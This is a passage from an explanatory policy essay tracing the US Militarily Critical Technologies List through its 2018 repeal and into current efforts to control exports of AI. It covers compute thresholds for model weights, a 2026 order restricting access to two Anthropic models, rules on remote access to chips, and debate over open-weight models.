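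It is much less likely that more money would have led licensing staff to use the list again. Commerce's complaint dated from 1982 and the Air Force's instruction from 1996, both long before the cuts. The strongest evidence is that DTSA still did not use the list after 2007, when the programme had twice the money, had revised every section and had an instruction requiring DTSA to consult the list. This evidence is imperfect because GAO began its audit in May 2012, when most entries were about three years old. Nobody seems to have measured how much officials used the list in 2009 and 2010, when it was most up to date.

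In 2010 the programme drafted a plan that might have addressed some of the complaints. Approved contributors would update entries online as soon as they had new information, and each technology would link to the matching entry in the binding control lists. The programme lacked the money to carry out most of the plan. It also got little response when it asked users what they needed from the new system, which suggests that many had already stopped using the list.

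### Seven years of a duty nobody performed

The Defense Department could not drop the list because the 1979 Act still required it. The Act had expired in August 2001, but presidents kept its provisions in force by renewing them every year under emergency powers. In 2013 GAO recommended that the department decide how best to meet the need for a technical reference and, if it chose something other than the MCTL, ask to be released from the requirement to maintain the list.

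In July 2015, the Defense Department asked for the next presidential notice to let the requirement to maintain the list lapse, and sent its case to the National Security Council. Commerce did not support the request. According to the DoD Inspector General, it worried that the exemption would need renewing every year and could complicate the renewal of the whole Act. The notice of 7 August 2015 extended the Act without the exemption, so the Defense Department remained responsible for a list it no longer maintained.

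Meanwhile, the binding lists were replacing the MCTL as the source of thresholds. Under a reform that took effect in stages from 2013, the government rewrote entries around measurable qualities such as accuracy, speed and wavelength. It also moved thousands of military items, mostly parts and components, from State's list to Commerce's. Pentagon officials told the inspectors that the revised lists were a workable alternative to the MCTL. Agencies could discuss adding a new technology once it became important enough, whereas the MCTL had followed a two-year cycle.

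The control lists cannot do everything the MCTL was meant to do. A Navy anti-tamper official said in 2013 that the lists would need more information before they could help protect weapons programmes. They also include only what the government has already decided to control, so an official who relies on them alone will not find out which critical technologies they omit.

Congress ended the requirement to keep the list in the defence authorisation law of 13 August 2018. Notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50* show that the law repealed section 5(d) of the 1979 Act, which had required the MCTL, along with the rest of the Act except three sections on penalties for export control violations and weapons proliferation. The Pentagon cancelled its instruction on the list in 2019.

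### The Pentagon's next list

The same 2018 law required the Pentagon to keep another list, updated every year, of the acquisition programmes, technologies, manufacturing capabilities and research areas that are critical to maintaining the American advantage over certain rival countries. A Pentagon office had been compiling a classified list of this kind since 2016, and a new task force took over the work in March 2019.

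GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* (2021) found some familiar faults in the 2019 edition. Navy officials said its descriptions were too vague to guide protection directly. Of the 11 military and civilian bodies GAO asked, only six confirmed that they had formally received it. Commerce, State and the Treasury, which leads reviews of foreign investment in American companies, had not. The anti-tamper office got a copy informally, through contacts in the armed services. Army officials feared that sending the list to too many people would be a security risk.

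The task force introduced a new procedure in February 2020. The armed services and other defence agencies now sort their programmes and technologies into three levels, according to how much a loss would harm military missions or strategy. They must also identify the exact element that needs protection. If only one sensor in a weapon is critical, only the sensor goes on the list. The task force then assigns protective measures to each level. The new procedure addresses two old criticisms of the MCTL, which was very broad and did not rank its contents.

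Progress was slow at first. By August 2020 only two bodies had finished their part, and the task force did not expect the 2020 edition to include the performance figures that the law required. The task force had not included the cost of protection in its planning, and left individual weapons programmes to pay for it.

The new list does not create licence requirements either. State and Commerce officials told GAO that if they received the list, they could use it to look for gaps in their own control lists. A Treasury official asked to receive copies promptly and suggested that a public version would show companies what the government wanted to protect. The Pentagon published a version of the MCTL in 1984 for much the same reason.

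The follow-up notes to GAO's *DOD Critical Technologies* record some improvement. In January 2021 the Pentagon sent out the 2020 list with instructions to pass it on to the relevant agencies, and that July it made its research and engineering office and other defence bodies responsible for the work. But in November 2024 it still had no measures of whether offices were carrying out the protections or whether the protections worked.

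The department also uses "critical" for a separate list of research priorities. In November 2025 it cut these "critical technology areas" from 14 to six, as McKenzie reported in *Department of Defense Narrows R&D Priorities List* (2025). One of the six is applied artificial intelligence, which the department wants to adopt faster.

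## What happens when governments try to list critical AI technologies?

The 2018 defence authorisation law that ended the MCTL also required the government to look for new technologies to control. It included the Export Control Reform Act, which replaced the 1979 Act and has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) explains. Section 1758 of the Act requires the President to run a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security.

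Unlike the MCTL, the section leads to binding controls. Under the new text in the U.S. Code, once the agencies have identified a technology, Commerce "shall establish appropriate controls". With some exceptions, these must include a licence requirement for countries under an American embargo or arms embargo, including China. The agencies must also consider how far other countries have developed the technology, whether controls would harm American research, and whether they would work. Congress did not define "emerging", "foundational" or "essential", and set no deadline for the first result.

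### Eleven branches of AI

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs dual-use export controls, began by asking the public for help. Its November 2018 notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, named 14 fields and gave the public 30 days to comment. One field was AI and machine learning, with 11 branches that included computer vision, speech processing, machine translation and game playing.

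The notice called these fields "representative" categories, within which officials would look for specific technologies that they could control without damaging American leadership, rather than controlling whole fields. But like "artificial intelligence" in the public MCTL of 1984, the entries gave exporters no measurable criteria. Under neural networks, for example, the notice listed time series prediction, which a supermarket can use to forecast sales. Officials also asked commenters how to define an emerging technology, which Congress had not done.

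Critics have faulted the effort for opposite reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* (2020) described AI as one of the "most diffuse and rapidly evolving" emerging technologies, which makes it hard to subject to trade controls. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute, argues that controls on all widely applicable training data and models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. By contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China criticised Commerce for not producing the lists of technologies that the law called for, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

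Commerce did eventually issue controls under section 1758, but hardly any concern AI. BIS's *Emerging Technology Division* counts 46 controls that the United States agreed on with other governments, none of which covers an AI model or a method of training one. Twenty-eight of them are on chemicals or toxins. Many of the rest have precise limits, such as the control on transistors with a peak power above 5 watts in a certain frequency range.

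In January 2020, the United States imposed one more control on its own, covering software designed to train neural networks to analyse satellite images and similar data. The control was far more specific than anything in the 2018 notice, but American officials failed to get the consensus they needed for the Wassenaar Arrangement to adopt it. Governments in CoCom, Wassenaar's predecessor, had also found it hard to agree unanimously. The control expired in January 2023.

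The White House publishes a separate list of critical and emerging technologies, which does not bind exporters. The August 2026 edition has 14 fields, one of them "Super intelligence (SI) and autonomy". China's government keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts, including some AI know-how.

### A number for model weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration tried using a measurable threshold to define which AI models to control. Its AI Diffusion Rule added an entry to the Commerce Control List for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in total. Developers can calculate this figure and officials can check it against the developers' records, but it measures the computation used to train a model and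 only indirectly what the model can do.

Nobody found out how well the entry worked, because in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". Commerce did not formally remove the entry until 19 November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule would also have set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, and industry and allied governments had protested about its effects. The rule's withdrawal is therefore weak evidence about the weights entry in particular.

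The threshold would have become outdated even if it had been enforced, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *r* every year, an ability that once took 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁶ ÷ *r*ᵗ after *t* years. The table shows the number of operations needed after two and four years, the MCTL's two update cycles, for three assumed rates.

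| Yearly fall in computation needed | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Tenfold | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.0 × 10²² |

At the threefold rate, the number of operations needed to build a model with the same ability would have dropped to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in the 22 months before Commerce removed the entry. That is less than a seventh of the controlled amount.

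Officials may want to stop a dangerous ability from spreading or to protect the American lead, and no single threshold serves both aims for long. To stop the spread, they have to keep lowering the threshold, and each cut brings in smaller developers. To protect the lead, they have to raise it as the leading companies' training runs grow, or they will end up requiring licenses for ordinary models. The MCTL's outdated microprocessor entries are an example of thresholds that weren't raised in time.

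### Two models by name

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted access to two new AI models without using a list. It told Anthropic by letter that the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreigners inside the United States and to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026).

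Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. The company replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. If the company's account of its own product was right, the order faced a domestic version of the foreign availability problem, since users could get the same help from a competitor. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

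The letter cited section 1758, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* That section allows interim controls on technologies that the interagency process has identified, and the process must include public comment. The letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, although the order covered foreigners of every nationality. BIS's tally of section 1758 controls still includes the expired satellite software control but has no entry for either Anthropic model.

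A letter from the Commerce Department can take effect the same day, which matters if a threat is urgent, whereas the MCTL's working groups needed years to revise a section. But exporters cannot plan around a letter that only one company has received. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce had often sent such letters about chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic directive "unprecedented". It also argues that private orders leave industry and the public uninformed about the threat. The Pentagon acknowledged much the same problem with its secret list in 1984.

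It is also unclear whether using a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's computers, counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, but never sees the weights or the source code. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it. Commerce might answer that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. According to the essay, this argument is strained because the rules on sharing software with foreigners in the United States exempt a program's machine-readable form, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June raised the same question about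 access.

Congress could settle which AI technologies export controls cover. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* describes two bipartisan bills, one to restrict remote access to advanced chips and the other to give Commerce authority over exports of certain AI systems. Requiring licenses for model weights might also conflict with free speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether weights are speech but wants any licensing scheme to include constitutional protections either way. Scientists raised a similar objection when the Pentagon used the MCTL to restrict unclassified research.

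### Chips, and who is using them

With the weights entry gone, the main American controls on AI are on computing hardware. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) distinguishes controls based on a list of items from controls based on the buyer or the intended use. The chip rules combine all three, so an exporter has to check the buyer and the intended use as well as the chip's specifications.

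The rule of 19 November 2026 closes a gap left by item lists. A Chinese company that cannot buy advanced chips can rent time on chips in another country, without any hardware entering China. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies that have their headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot stay below the limit by spreading one customer's computing across them.

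Morrison Foerster adds that the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. The rule exempts many sales to American-owned companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

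This rule has a measurable threshold, but it depends on what exporters know about their customers and on data centres tracking who uses their machines. The Bucy panel distrusted safeguards of this kind. Commerce issued the rule, but according to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, which is also unusual. The Pentagon, which wrote the MCTL, does not appear in that account.

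### Do Bucy's categories fit AI?

Writers on AI export controls seem to rarely mention the MCTL or the Bucy Report, though some doubt that older controls are a good model. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) contrasts technologies such as AI with the original targets of export controls, which had clear military uses. The contrast is weaker for the controls of the 1970s and 1980s, when the Bucy panel was already dealing with chips and computers.

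Section 1758 retains parts of the panel's thinking. Commerce does not have to require a licence when a company sells a foreign buyer a finished item that it generally offers to its customers. It also does not have to require one for equipment and operating instructions if the buyer could not use the equipment to produce critical technologies. The first exception reflects the panel's low ranking of ordinary product sales, and the second reflects its concern about keystone equipment.

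Training methods and the experience of research staff are the closest AI equivalent of the know-how that concerned the panel. They let a company build the next model as well as the present one, and they move when people change jobs. Existing controls cover little of this. SIPRI explains that controls on "technology" normally attach to a listed item and apply only to information "required" for that item's controlled performance. A basic learning algorithm has so many uses that it seldom meets this test, and most such algorithms are public, which generally exempts them. A data set that an arms maker has labelled for a particular targeting system is much easier to classify. The panel would have most wanted to protect the unpublished methods of leading laboratories, but these are also the hardest for an official to describe in a list entry without revealing them.

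Chipmaking machines fit the keystone category well, since few firms can make the most advanced ones and a chip factory cannot operate without them. Advanced chips fit less neatly because, although they are equipment for producing AI models, a developer needs thousands of them, and they are ordinary commercial products with many buyers. The panel also assumed that a country had to possess a keystone machine to benefit from it, but a customer can use a chip remotely from another continent.

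Access to a hosted model resembles a product sale, which the panel considered an ineffective way to transfer technology. The provider teaches the customer nothing about how it trained the model. Distillation complicates this, because a rival can train its own model on large numbers of the hosted model's answers. The panel's doubts about reverse engineering still partly hold. Distillation can pass on abilities, but the rival needs its own chips and engineers, and it does not learn how the original developer will make its next advance.

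Access to a hosted model is easy to stop but hard to restrict selectively, as the June order showed. Anthropic cut off every user soon after the letter arrived, but it could not separate foreigners from Americans. No software company could cut off copies that customers had already downloaded, which gives reason to doubt an article in Tech Policy Press that suggests hosted access may be even harder to regulate than software.

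Model weights are hard to place in the panel's ranking. One can argue that they are a finished product, because they run as delivered, come with no teaching, and do not contain the training data or the reasons behind the developer's choices. On that view, a sale of weights without instructions would belong near the bottom, and the buyer's knowledge would start to go out of date immediately.

But the panel ranked products low because it assumed that the buyer of a computer could not easily make another. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies at almost no cost, train the model further for a new purpose, or remove its safeguards. SIPRI describes weights as "essentially the 'knowledge' of the model", and according to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone access to them probably counts as releasing technology. In these respects weights are like know-how, which no government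 can take back.

Neither label determines how tightly to control them. The panel's question about a product's "intrinsic utility", meaning what it lets its owner do, is more useful here. An official using it would test whether a model gives its holder a significant military ability, which a count of training operations can only suggest. However, further training can change the answer after the model is exported.

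### When anyone can download a rival model

Section 1758 requires agencies to consider foreign development but, unlike the 1979 Act, does not require Commerce to drop a control when buyers can get the item abroad. This matters for AI because anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observed that these models were rapidly closing the gap with closed ones and that nobody can recall them after release. By late 2026, the best open-weight models were Chinese and some months behind the leading American models.

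That lead is very short compared with the eight-year limit on controls that the National Academies proposed in 1991. If a Chinese developer will publish a comparable model within months, a licence requirement for American weights cannot delay foreign buyers for much longer than that. The general gap is only a rough guide, because a particular ability, such as finding software flaws, may take more or less time to appear in an open model. Officials would have to measure the delay for each ability separately.

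Some American officials blame distillation for part of China's progress. They responded by suggesting export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, according to an August 2026 article in Tech Policy Press. If they are right about distillation, American companies create some of the foreign availability themselves by selling access to their models, and stricter checks on customers could lengthen America's lead. But an American export control cannot withdraw weights that a Chinese company has already published, and could at most deter American firms from hosting or using them. Lawfare reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had called sanctions "on the table", while Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models.

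A contribution to Just Security argues that if restrictions made American open models unavailable, most governments, universities and start-ups would turn to Chinese ones, because they cannot afford to build frontier models and will adapt open ones instead. Another article in Lawfare calls it a fallacy that denying AI to rivals keeps the United States ahead. Both arguments are stronger for models than for hardware. Khawam holds that controls can still work after publication if they apply at the right chokepoints, and advanced chips are an obvious candidate, because someone who downloads a large model for free still needs many of them to run it for millions of users.
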